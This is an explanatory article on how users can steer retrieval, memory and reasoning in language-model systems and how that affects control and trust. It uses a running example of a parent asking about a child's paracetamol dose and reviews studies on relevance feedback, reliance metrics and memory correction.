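# User steering of retrieval and reasoning in language-model systems: effects on control and trust

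## What does it mean to steer retrieval and reasoning?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one word or word fragment at a time. On its own, it answers from what training left in its parameters, the numbers that stop changing when training ends. Developers therefore build other components around it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first finds passages in a document collection and then writes its answer with those passages as input. Memory is information about a user or earlier conversations that a system stores and uses in later conversations. Chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. *RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which 60% of companies' language-model systems used some form of RAG.

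These components produce things a person can read and change, such as a search query, a list of passages or a stored fact. A user steers the system when they change what it looks up, remembers or reasons from in order to alter its output. A feedback loop forms when the system shows the user something and the user's response changes what the system does next.

### One question from start to finish

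Suppose a parent types, "How much paracetamol can Ella have for her fever?" Ella is four. In an earlier conversation, the system stored that she is the user's daughter, that she weighs 12 kg, and when she was born. The weight is now a year out of date.

The simplest kind of RAG handles this badly. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the standard system as sending one literal query, taking the top few passages and pasting them into a fixed prompt (the text that the model receives). Ella's name doesn't help a document search, and the closest match for the remaining words may well be a leaflet for adults.

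Xu and colleagues describe the steps of a fuller system. A language model may first rewrite the question to improve the search. A planning step then picks the sources (a document database, an outside search engine, even a human expert) and the search method. The documents are usually split into chunks and stored in a vector database. Each chunk is stored with an embedding, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The system converts the query into an embedding too and fetches the nearest chunks. A reranking step orders these chunks and removes duplicates and irrelevant material. The system combines the remaining chunks with the original question, and the model uses both to write its answer. A final check may run before the user sees the answer.

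If the rewriting step turns the parent's question into "paracetamol dose fever", leaving out the child's age, the search returns adult guidance. The reranker puts an adult leaflet first because it matches the words well. The model correctly reasons from the leaflet that the maximum single dose is one gram, and cites it. The leaflet is genuine and the citation is accurate, but the dose is several times too high for a four-year-old.

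Memory could have prevented this by using the stored date of birth to specify in the query that Ella is a child, but memory can also cause errors when it is out of date. *QUMem* (2026), a design for personalised memory, distinguishes RAG, which mostly retrieves outside knowledge, from memory, which draws on a user's own changing history. It sorts that history into facts, preferences and transferable insights, and organises what it retrieves by source, date and relevance to the current task. The date matters for Ella because children's doses depend on weight, so a system that relies on last year's weight of 12 kg may suggest too low a dose.

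Some systems try to catch such errors without the user's help. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes Self-RAG, in which developers train the model to decide when it needs to search, judge whether a passage is relevant and check whether the evidence supports its claims. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built and tested CORA, a dermatology assistant that runs a similar loop. It assesses whether the evidence is sufficient, rewrites the query around the gaps and searches again. CORA met its own standard for sufficient evidence within three rounds on only 45.5% of 4,855 examination-style questions. A relevance check might reject Ella's adult leaflet, but a support check will pass it because the leaflet does support the answer.

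### Where the user can step in

Researchers have built tools for steering at several of these points. *GuidedRAG* (2026) lets a user narrow the collection before the search starts. *RAGTrace* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets users examine how passages and answer relate, diagnose a retrieval error and change the search strategy. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) addresses a later point in the process with a planning mode for a spreadsheet assistant. Users can add, remove, reorder or reword the steps before the assistant carries them out, or run only part of the plan and look at the result.

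| Point | What the user can do | In Ella's case | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Reword the question or the search terms | Add "aged four" | One answer, though the wording stays in the conversation |
| Sources | Choose or exclude collections | Search children's guidance only | One answer, or longer if the product saves the setting |
| Passages | Remove, add or reorder what came back | Drop the adult leaflet | One answer; the leaflet stays in the collection |
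| Memories | Correct, add or delete a stored fact | Replace 12 kg with 16 kg | Persists into later conversations, if the store itself changes |
| Plan | Edit the steps before the system runs them | Insert "check dose by weight" | One task |
| Reasoning | Correct a line of the intermediate text | Strike out the adult maximum | One answer |
| Answer | Reply with a correction or ask for a new version | "She is four, not an adult" | The rest of the conversation, unless the system stores it |

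Products vary a good deal in which controls they offer at each point and how reliably a change persists. The points in the table also differ in what the user has to know. The parent can restrict the sources knowing only that Ella is a child, but correcting the final figure requires knowing the right dose, which is what the parent was asking. Correcting the reasoning falls in between, because a parent who doesn't know the dose can still spot the error from the phrase "for adults".

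A user's change can cause problems whether or not it persists. A parent who removes the adult leaflet today may see it again next month if the system doesn't save that change. But if the parent enters a child's weight as 61 kg instead of 16 and the system saves it, the mistake can affect the answer to every later dose question.

Steering differs from training on user ratings. When a user clicks a thumbs-down button, the developer may collect the rating and later pool it with many others to adjust the model's parameters. Any effect comes later and reaches other users too, and the rating doesn't correct Ella's current answer. Steering leaves the parameters alone and changes the material in the prompt or the memory store. Xu and colleagues describe this kind of feedback as "just-in-time", meaning that a person's comment goes into the prompt and immediately informs the model's planning and reasoning.

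### Control as felt and as measured

Steering can be judged by whether the user feels in control (which researchers ask about in questionnaires), whether the output changed as the user intended, and whether it became more correct. A user may feel in control of a system that ignores every setting, or powerless over one that responds exactly as asked. Steering can also change the output as intended but make it less correct, as it would if the parent wrongly insisted that Ella weighs 40 kg and the system raised the dose accordingly.

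In a study by Kumar and colleagues, 24 people did open-ended spreadsheet tasks both with the planning mode and with an assistant that started work right away. They rated the planning mode higher for creativity support and for collaboration with the machine, but the researchers found no notable differences in the finished workbooks. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference. The planning mode also combined editable plans with clarifying questions from the assistant, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of editing the plan.

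For chatbots in general, *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) reports that users' satisfaction exceeds their sense of control by 0.72 standard deviations, a medium-to-large gap that trust does little to explain. The paper suggests that the gap arises because users' corrections may have no lasting effect on the next turn or session. This explanation is an interpretation of survey answers and was not tested by varying whether corrections lasted. It fits earlier research, described in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), which found that people who feel their feedback changes nothing can end up more frustrated than people with no controls.

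*The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy et al., 2025) retested this with 762 participants, who browsed a Twitter feed with a working slider, a sham slider or no slider. The sham slider raised satisfaction only slightly, far less than in the original study, and only among people who used it. Feeds differ greatly from language models, and users can check a drug dose given by a model in a way that nobody can check a feed's ranking. Still, satisfaction with a control is weak evidence that the control does anything.

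*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) treats a text as a point in a space whose dimensions are measurable attributes, such as reading difficulty and length, each scaled from 0 to 1. The original text is $z_0$, the text the user wants is $z^*$ and the text the model delivers is $\hat z$. The steering error is the distance $\|\hat z - z^*\|$, which has two components. Miscalibration is the component along the requested direction (too much or too little change), divided by the size of the requested change, $\|z^* - z_0\|$. Side effects are the component at right angles to the request, divided by the size of the change the model made, $\|\hat z - z_0\|$.

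Say the parent asks for the dosing leaflet in much plainer words at the same length. The original has difficulty 0.8 and length 0.5, the target is (0.4, 0.5), and the model returns (0.5, 0.3). The steering error is about 0.22. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 25%, because the text got simpler but not by enough. The side effect is 0.2/0.36, or about 55%, because the text also got shorter, which the parent didn't ask for, and the missing lines could be the ones about the maximum daily dose.

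Chang and colleagues ran 2,048 rewriting requests of this kind. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model they tested, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random guessing. Its median side-effect score was 0.718, the best of any model tested. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models probably score differently. The decomposition still applies, and a test that checks only whether the text got simpler would miss most of the problems.

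### Trust, reliance and two ratios

Trust is the user's attitude towards the system, while reliance is what the user does with its output. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, take this distinction from earlier research on automation and point out that either can occur without the other. A parent may follow a chatbot's dosing advice because every pharmacy is shut, despite trusting it very little. Another parent may generally trust the same chatbot but reject its answer of one gram.

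*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Their ratings account for about 18% of the variation in their behavior, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing people's decisions.

Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is accurate and low where it is not. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured these behaviours. The studies differ in how they count cases where the user's initial answer, the system's answer and the user's final answer are all wrong. The older convention counts these cases as over-reliance. Schemmer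 and colleagues exclude them because, they argue, the system only confirmed an error the user had already made. Ten studies follow each convention, so over-reliance rates from the two groups aren't comparable.

Schemmer and colleagues ask the user to answer alone, then show the system's advice, then ask again. They keep only the cases where advice and first answer conflict, and compute two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the user was at first wrong and the system right, and gives the share in which the user switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the user was at first right and the system wrong, and gives the share in which the user kept the right answer:

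$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{switches to the right answer}}{\text{user wrong, system right}}\qquad \text{RSR}=\frac{\text{right answers kept}}{\text{user right, system wrong}}$$

A hypothetical example shows why both are needed. A nurse checks 100 prescriptions for children and decides whether each dose is safe. The system then gives its own verdict, and the nurse decides again.

| Nurse's first answer | System's answer | Decisions | What the nurse does |
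|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps the right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the wrong answer |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 15, keeps the wrong answer in 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Holds firm in 4, gives up the right answer in 6 |

RAIR is 15/20, or 75%. RSR is 4/10, or 40%. The nurse gains 15 right answers and loses 6, so accuracy rises by 9 points, from 70% to 79%. A study that reported only accuracy would call this a success, yet the nurse abandoned most of the correct answers that the system contradicted. The system alone scores 80%, so all the nurse's checking did slightly worse than blind obedience, while a nurse who could always tell good advice from bad would have reached 90%. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for a pair that outperforms both the person and the system working alone, and this pair fails the test. (Real figures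 can be more balanced: Chanda and colleagues measured a RAIR of 64.3% and an RSR of 64.6% among 46 physicians.)

The ratios can also show changes that a trust scale misses. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a simple text classifier. For about half of them, the classifier also highlighted the words behind its classification. RAIR was 38.9% with the highlighting and 29.6% without, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while RSR barely differed. Average trust was nearly the same in both groups, 4.4 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

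Neither ratio records why someone switched. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues that outcome measures can't distinguish reasoned reliance from blind compliance. For example, a nurse who looked up the dose before switching counts the same as one who switched without checking.

Steering makes both ratios harder to apply because they assume that the system's advice doesn't change. When a user removes a passage or corrects a memory, the advice changes, and a researcher has to decide whether to use the system's answer from before or after the change. The ratios also need a first answer from the user, and Ella's parent had none. Suppose we record a wild guess as the parent's first answer, and both the guess and the system's answer of one gram are wrong. The parent then notices the words "for adults", repeats the search in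 children's guidance and gets the right dose. Schemmer and colleagues classify a case like that as collaboration, which counts towards neither RAIR nor RSR.

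## How can a user change what the system looks up?

A similarity search often scores each chunk by the dot product of its embedding and the query's. The system multiplies each number in the query's embedding by the corresponding number in the chunk's, then adds the products. To get different passages, a user can change either the query's embedding or which chunks the system scores.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has a meaning a person could name. Ella's case can be shown with two invented numbers, the first high for text about adult doses and the second high for text about children's doses. The parent's query, which lost Ella's age in the rewriting step, is (1.0, 0.2). The adult leaflet is (1.0, 0.1) and the children's leaflet is (0.2, 1.0). The adult leaflet scores 1.0 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.02 and the children's leaflet scores 0.40, so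 the adult leaflet comes first.

### Marking results as relevant or irrelevant

Search engines had a remedy for this long before language models. In relevance feedback, as *Dynamic Query Modification for Binary Locality Sensitive Hashing* (2026) describes it, the user marks each result as relevant or not relevant, and the system builds a new query from the marks and searches again. The classic way to build that query is Rocchio's algorithm, which moves the query towards the average of the relevant documents and away from the average of the irrelevant ones:

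$$q_{\text{new}} = a\,q_{\text{old}} + b\,\bar d_{\text{relevant}} - c\,\bar d_{\text{irrelevant}}$$

The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much the old query, the relevant marks and the irrelevant marks count. A conventional choice is $a = 1$, $b = 0.75$ and $c = 0.15$, which gives relevant marks five times the weight of irrelevant ones. If the parent marks the children's leaflet as relevant and the adult leaflet as irrelevant, the first number of the new query is 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.15 × 1.0 = 1.0, and the second is 0.2 + 0.75 × 1.0 − 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.935. The children's leaflet now scores 1.135 and the adult leaflet about 1.09, so their order reverses.

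It flips only just, and it takes both marks to do it:

| What the parent marks | New query | Children's leaflet | Adult leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.40 | 1.02 |
| Adult leaflet irrelevant | (0.85, 0.185) | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| Children's leaflet relevant | (1.15, 0.95) | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Both | (1.0, 0.935) | 1.135 | 1.09 |
| Both, in two rounds | (1.0, 1.67) | 1.87 | 1.17 |

As the last row shows, a second round with the same marks turns a narrow lead into a wide one, which is why systems apply the algorithm repeatedly.

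Much recent research keeps Rocchio's formula but replaces the user's feedback with feedback that the system produces. *A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs* (2026) applies this method to embeddings. According to *Directional Posterior Feedback Fusion for Query Reformulation in Dense Retrieval* (2026), the oldest version of the method is to assume that the top results of the first search are useful and move the query towards them. This saves the user work when the first search was roughly right. In Ella's case, though, the top result is the adult leaflet, so treating it as relevant would move the query to (1.75, 0.275) and widen the adult leaflet's lead from 0.62 to 1.15.

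A newer version, HyDE, has a language model write a hypothetical document that answers the question, then searches with that document's embedding. If the question doesn't mention a child, the hypothetical document probably won't either. The form of Rocchio's formula in *Revisiting Feedback Models for HyDE* (2025) also has no term for irrelevant documents, so it can't use a user's rejection of a document.

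### Rewording, restricting and removing

The parent can also move the query by adding "aged four" to the question, without having seen the right leaflet first. The effect is hard to predict, though. One participant in the RAGTrace study by Cheng and colleagues found that the results changed when they put quotation marks around key terms or added words about the general theme.

Rewording a query also won't retrieve information that the collection lacks. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with an invented medical researcher who asks about a patient's chest pain. Adding phrases about possible diagnoses to the query improves the answer a little, but the answer stays too shallow until the researcher adds a collection of medical papers. Xu and colleagues note that some of the missing knowledge may never have been written down. They describe systems in which an expert supplies it directly, for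 instance by explaining what the columns of a private dataset mean.

A user can also restrict which sources the system searches, which keeps competing documents out of the results. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 on 721 questions about medical guidelines, with and without a set of retrieval tools called ToolUniverse. The tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance from 79.7% to 85.3% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 78.1% to 76.9%. The paper attributes the drop mainly to conflicts between retrieved documents, where a search of the medical literature had found the right guideline and a general web search then added other material. Switching off the web search might have avoided the problem, but the paper compares having the tools with having none, so it doesn't measure how much a restriction would help.

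Similarity scores are a poor way to detect such conflicts, because two documents that disagree about a dose are usually about the same thing. In a collection covering 1,476 medicines, *Contradictions in Context* (2025) found more than 5,400 pairs of documents with strong signs of contradiction, including some pairs that were very similar in meaning. When the retrieved documents included contradictory ones, the models' scores dropped by 18.2% on average.

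This supports letting users remove passages, but removal can also make answers worse. In *CUE-R* (2026), a small model, Qwen-3 8B, answered 58% of 200 questions correctly with its retrieved passages and 22% without any. A user who removes a bad passage without replacing it may lower the model's accuracy towards 22%. The model's answer may also give no sign that evidence is missing. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong models with insufficient material often made up an answer when they should have declined.

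### Controls in a deep-research product

Some of these controls are now in ordinary products, such as ChatGPT's deep research mode, which searches many sources and writes a report with citations. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the system proposes a research plan, which the user can review and edit before the search starts. The user can also list websites and choose whether the system searches only those sites or searches the whole web and gives them more weight.

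Users can keep steering after the research starts. OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025), a training page updated in September 2026, tells users to watch the live progress and the running plan, and to interrupt if they want to clarify the request, narrow its scope or add sources. Users can also connect private collections, such as a company's document store, which the system may read but not alter. The finished report includes a list of the sources used and a history of the research.

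For a question like the parent's, strictly limiting the search to two children's hospitals would exclude the adult leaflet, unless one of the hospitals hosts it, but it would also exclude a recent safety warning from the medicines regulator. Prioritising the hospitals instead would allow the search to include the warning, though possibly the leaflet too.

These are a company's descriptions of its own product, and they include no measurements of how closely the research follows an edited plan or how often a mid-run change improves the report. OpenAI also advises people with urgent questions to use standard chat or search, which are faster, and recommends deep research to those who want explicit control over sources. Someone who needs a quick answer, such as a parent whose child has a fever, would therefore probably have fewer controls than someone with more time.

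### What people did with a diagnostic tool

RAGTrace lets users see which chunks of text a search returned, compare them with the results of a different search, and replace the evidence behind an answer to see how the answer changes. Users can also set how many chunks the model receives and which keywords the search should favour.

Cheng and colleagues had 11 people, four RAG researchers and seven experts in other fields, examine a system that used Llama3-70B with a Wikipedia collection of about 20 million chunks. Each participant chose three questions from a set of 300, judged the system's answers, and looked for the causes of bad ones. They then adjusted the retrieval settings, reworded prompts or brought in other data.

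Participants could distinguish several kinds of failure. One used the tool to check whether the collection lacked the content. Others traced an answer back to its chunks to see whether it was right for good reasons or only looked right. Participants disagreed about how to fix the failures. One reported that, in several tests, removing noisy documents had improved precision more than adding context, while another preferred to keep the collection complete and leave the sorting to the ranking algorithm. Some wanted more automated guidance, but others worried that it would hide the messy raw results, which they found useful for diagnosis.

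The participants rated the tool's usability at 6.18 out of 7 and their own success at 16.73 out of 20, but the study doesn't show whether the answers improved. Cheng and colleagues chose not to have outsiders evaluate the changes because participants had set their own goals, which an external standard might not fit. That is a fair reason, but it leaves only the participants' opinions of their own work. The study also had no comparison group, and all participants already had experience with language models.

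To measure the effect of control, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the same retrieval system with or without the controls, then score the answers they end up with. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) reports a controlled study with a similar method, but it varied whether people saw an explanation, such as the sources of an answer. Participants picked the more trustworthy of two RAG answers, first without the explanation and then with it. The explanations steered them towards the better answer, although clarity and prior knowledge also influenced their choices. Participants could not change what the system retrieved, so the study does not show what effect that control would have.

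### Labels that spread from one document to the next

Marking results helps with one query. In *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li and Chen (2026) propose TrustPropRAG, a method meant to make a mark last and apply to documents that nobody has looked at. It treats the collection as a graph whose nodes are the documents. A supportive edge joins two documents that should be about equally reliable, either because they come from the same source or because a small language model judges that they support each other. A contradictory edge joins two documents that can't both be right.

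Each document $i$ gets a trust score $\tau_i$ between 0 and 1. (This is an estimate of the document's reliability and has nothing to do with a user's trust in the system.) The method looks for the scores that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{\text{supportive}} w_{ij}(\tau_i-\tau_j)^2 \;+ \sum_{\text{contradictory}} w_{ij}(\tau_i+\tau_j-1)^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\text{labelled}}(\tau_i-y_i)^2$$

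The first term penalises unequal scores for documents that support each other. The second penalises giving the two sides of a contradiction both high scores or both low scores. The third pulls each labelled document's score towards its label $y_i$, which is 0.9 for reliable and 0.1 for unreliable. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the confidence in an edge, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the labels, which Li and Chen set to 1.

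For example, a graph might contain three pages about children's doses, with every edge weight at 1. A hospital page agrees with a pharmacy page, and a forum post contradicts the pharmacy page. If someone labels the hospital page reliable, scores of 0.9 for the hospital page, 0.9 for the pharmacy page and 0.1 for the forum post bring the sum to zero, so one label determines all three scores. If someone else then wrongly labels the forum post reliable, the scores that minimize the sum become 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7, and the forum post ties with the hospital page. In a larger graph, correct labels on other nearby documents can outweigh the mistake. Li and Chen also prove that a label's possible influence shrinks exponentially with the number of edges it crosses.

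For each question, the system ranks documents by a weighted average of trust score (60%) and similarity (40%). It also puts the trust scores in the prompt and instructs the model to prefer documents with high scores.

For the test, Li and Chen drew 300 questions from each of three public question sets and added fluent false documents for half of them. The labels were simulated. The researchers knew which documents were false, so they took a random sample and had each one labelled correctly by a program, except where they flipped labels on purpose to imitate mistakes. With 30% of the documents labelled and GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, the results on two of the question sets were:

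| Method | Correct answers | True documents among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 31% | 51% |
| Labels used, but not spread | 36% | 62% |
| Labels spread, edges from the text only | 44% | 79% |
| Labels spread, all edges | 49% | 92% |

Li and Chen also varied the number and quality of the labels in a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash on one question set. Accuracy rose sharply once 10% of the documents had labels, and more slowly after that. Even when 40% of the labels were wrong, the method did better than with no labels, regardless of how many documents were labeled.

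The third row of the table is a fairer guide than the fourth. The researchers had no information about sources for these two question sets, so they invented it, and they put true and false documents into separate groups. A same-source edge could therefore never join a true document to a false one, although on a real website it could. The edges from the text didn't have this advantage. Although the small language model found only about a fifth of the contradictions, spreading the labels still beat using them directly. On 100 questions with real web pages that disagree, the method got 59 right, against 48 for ordinary RAG and 56 for the best rival.

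Flipped labels may be less harmful than real human errors. People are likely to be fooled by the same persuasive pages, and errors that cluster on related documents would reinforce each other along the supportive edges. The number of labels needed is also a concern. Ten percent of the smallest test collection, which has 805 documents, is about 80 labels, while ten percent of the Wikipedia collection from the RAGTrace study would be two million.

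Li and Chen suggest that trust labels could come from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, traced back to the documents behind each answer, though they consider such feedback costly to collect. In Ella's case, a thumbs-down from the parent on the one-gram answer would lower the adult leaflet's trust label, even though everything in the leaflet is true of adults. The leaflet could then rank lower for the next adult who asks about a headache, whereas a relevance mark would have moved it down for this question only.

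### Documents the user never sees

Users can mark only the results the system shows them. If the first page of results holds five adult leaflets, the parent can reject all five but has none to approve. With rejection alone, the children's leaflet in the worked example stays well behind, at 0.36 against 0.87. Deleting the five doesn't solve this either, because the sixth result may be another adult leaflet.

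A user can find a document that the search missed by rewording the query or restricting which sites are searched, if the user has some idea of what is missing. The parent does, because Ella's age is an obvious detail to add. Someone who has never heard of a safety warning has no reason to search for it, and a list of the sources used, like the one in a deep-research report, won't show what the search missed.

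Cheng and colleagues' RAGTrace partly solves this problem. It searches with the question and its known correct answer combined, to retrieve the chunks the system should have found, and shows them beside the chunks the system did find. One participant called this comparison the most useful part of the tool because it showed what information had been lost. The method suits a developer who is testing a system on questions with known answers, but Ella's parent, who is asking for the dose, has no answer to search with.

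### When the model answers from its training

Even if the parent gets the children's leaflet into the prompt, the model may still answer from what it learned about paracetamol in training. Earlier studies disagreed on how often this happens. In one, models ignored a passage that contradicted their training about 47% of the time; in another, they followed it about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to how the passages were written. The first study swapped names in existing passages, which left clues that something was wrong, while the second used fluent new text. The paper bases this explanation on the earlier studies and doesn't test it.

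What he did test was the effect of the conversation before the document arrives. He asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and their makers, and gave them a one-sentence document with a wrong answer. When the document came together with the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already answered the question in an earlier turn, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. The drop was steepest for famous subjects:

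| Model, after answering once | Obscure subjects | Famous subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 43% |

For the parent, this is a reason to restrict the sources before asking, since a leaflet supplied after the model has answered "one gram" may have less effect. The test isn't a close match, because the parent's leaflet is correct and the test's documents were all false. A model that kept its earlier answer was therefore often right to do so. More encouragingly, in a version where the prompt only reminded the model of its earlier answer, Llama followed the document on 83% of the questions it had got wrong, where a user's document is most likely to be needed, and on 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no clear difference.

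In medicine, a fact's popularity may not be what makes a model hard to persuade. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were hardest to persuade on facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that this predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found the reverse when he used the number of edits to a database entry as a sign of instability. However, his facts included ones that don't change, such as who directed a film, and he suggests that the choice of facts explains the disagreement. Dosing guidance does change, so it is more like the facts in the first study.

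A user can change how much a model relies on a document by giving it an instruction. Jeripity Venkata tested this on 100 of the same questions, using documents that were wrong. When told to answer only from the document, all five models followed it every time. When told to ignore the document and use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 still followed the document 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%. Telling a model to answer only from the document is useful to a parent who has the right leaflet, but if the leaflet is wrong, the instruction removes whatever resistance the model had. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise concludes that making a model rely more on its passages can do harm when its own knowledge should prevail.

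Training can also affect how well a model uses a document it follows. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia passages on famous topics and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, keeping the structure and the questions the same. All nine models they tested did worse on reasoning questions whose answers the replacements had changed, by up to 15.7% on one type of question. The models rarely gave the real-world answer they might have memorised, so they had used the invented passage but reasoned less well with it. Models could have the same difficulty with a hospital's internal dosing protocol that was not in their training data, even when a user has correctly included it in the prompt.

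## How can a user correct what the system remembers?

A memory can affect a system's answers for months, whereas a parent who limits one search to children's guidance changes only one answer. The user also may not know that the memory exists.

A memory goes through five steps. First, the system writes it, either because the user asks ("remember that Ella weighs 16 kg") or because the system infers something from a conversation. It then stores the memory as a short note, a file on a topic, or part of a running summary. When the user asks something later, the system selects the memories that seem relevant and places them in the prompt with the question. Finally, the system or the user revises or deletes the memory.

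Once a memory is in the prompt, it works much like a retrieved passage, except that the model has less information to check it against. A model may reject a false leaflet about paracetamol because its training data covered the drug, but that data contained nothing about Ella. In Jeripity Venkata's test, some models nearly always followed a false document supplied with the question, so they would probably seldom reject a false sentence about Ella.

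### One wrong memory in three answers

Suppose Ella's cousin gets a rash after taking amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. Ella's parent asks a chatbot whether the rash means an allergy, without saying whose child has it. Ella is the only child in the chatbot's memory, so it infers that she has the rash and stores "Ella is allergic to penicillin".

Over the next few months, the parent asks three questions that have nothing to do with the cousin. The parent notices the mistake at the second one, a medical form for Ella's nursery, and can either correct the form or correct the memory as well:

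| Question | Answer with the wrong memory | If the parent corrects only the form | If the parent also corrects the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What might a doctor prescribe for Ella's ear infection? | Leaves out amoxicillin | Too late to change | Too late to change |
| Can you fill in Ella's nursery form? | Lists a penicillin allergy | Right | Right |
| How do I give Ella the amoxicillin she was prescribed? | Warns the parent not to give it | Still warns the parent | Explains how to give it |

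The first answer leaves out a drug but may contain no false statement, which makes its error the hardest to catch. A parent who doesn't know which drugs doctors usually prescribe won't notice the omission. The form shows the error in words, so the parent can correct it without medical knowledge.

In some products, telling the chatbot "Ella has no allergies" also changes the stored memory. The parent can't tell from a corrected form whether the memory has changed, so they need to check the memory settings.

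### Storing the correction itself

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022), an early design, stored users' corrections rather than facts about the users. It used GPT-3, which often misunderstood what users were asking for. When a user wanted a word similar to "good", for example, GPT-3 might offer "wood", which only sounds similar. *MemPrompt* therefore had the model state how it understood each question along with its answer.

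This lets a user correct the model without knowing the right answer. Ella's parent doesn't know the right paracetamol dose, but could object to a line such as "this question is about an adult's dose".

MemPrompt saves the user's correction together with the question that led to it. When a new question is similar enough to a saved one, the system attaches the old correction to the new question. A user who has explained that "similar to" means "with a similar meaning" can then ask for a word similar to "surprised" and get a synonym. The method assumes that a model makes similar mistakes on similar questions.

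Madaan and colleagues tested this with simulated users. When GPT-3 made a mistake, a program supplied the right clarification, though in some runs it did so only half the time. They compared MemPrompt with GPT-3 alone and, on two tasks, with a simpler method that filled the prompt with the most recent corrections:

| Task | GPT-3 alone | Recent corrections in the prompt | MemPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
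| Word relations, such as synonyms | 37% | 80% | 98% |
| Unscrambling words | 77% | 91% | 90% |
| Moral judgements, corrected by category | 48.3% | Not tested | 60.0% |
| Moral judgements, corrected in free text | 34.4% | Not tested | 45.2% |

For the two tasks involving words, the figures measure how often GPT-3 interpreted the question correctly. When it did, its answer was almost always right. The gains were largest on the kinds of question it had misinterpreted most often. Correct interpretation of requests for homophones (words that sound alike) rose from 13% to 98%, while for one kind of scrambled word it fell from 98% to 95%.

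An accurate correction can still cause an error if the system applies it to the wrong question. In one test case, a person had looked up an ex-girlfriend on Instagram and felt great that she was less pretty than before. The system retrieved a correction about looking at someone's social media and called the behaviour good. According to the reference answer, the question was about judging people by their looks, and the behaviour was bad. Poor retrieval accounted for about a third of a sample of GPT-3's misreadings on the free-text moral task. Ella's parent could have the same problem if they asked about their own headache and the system retrieved a correction such as "use children's doses".

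The simulated users also never gave a wrong or malicious correction, and the system served one user at a time. Madaan and colleagues acknowledge that real users could do harm on purpose and that a shared store would have to handle conflicting corrections.

### From corrections to a profile

Current products store much more than corrections, and the model selects much of what they store. For example, Anthropic offers developers a memory tool for its model, Claude. According to Anthropic, Claude checks a directory of files before starting a task and can create, update and delete those files itself.

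According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version of ChatGPT's memory, released in April 2024, saved a memory only when it had a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". A year later, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which draws on many past conversations without the user having to ask. In 2026, OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory around that process.

OpenAI's main reason was that saved memories go out of date. In its example, a user who once asked for dinner recommendations in Singapore returns home and asks for takeaway, and the system suggests restaurants in Singapore. The new process should rewrite "You're going to Singapore in July" as a past trip once July is over. It might also help with Ella's weight if the system marks last year's figure as old, though it can't work out the new one.

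OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, the new system is better at recalling relevant facts. Its three stated aims for memory are to carry useful context forward, follow preferences and stay current. They don't include making sure a fact stays corrected after a user corrects it.

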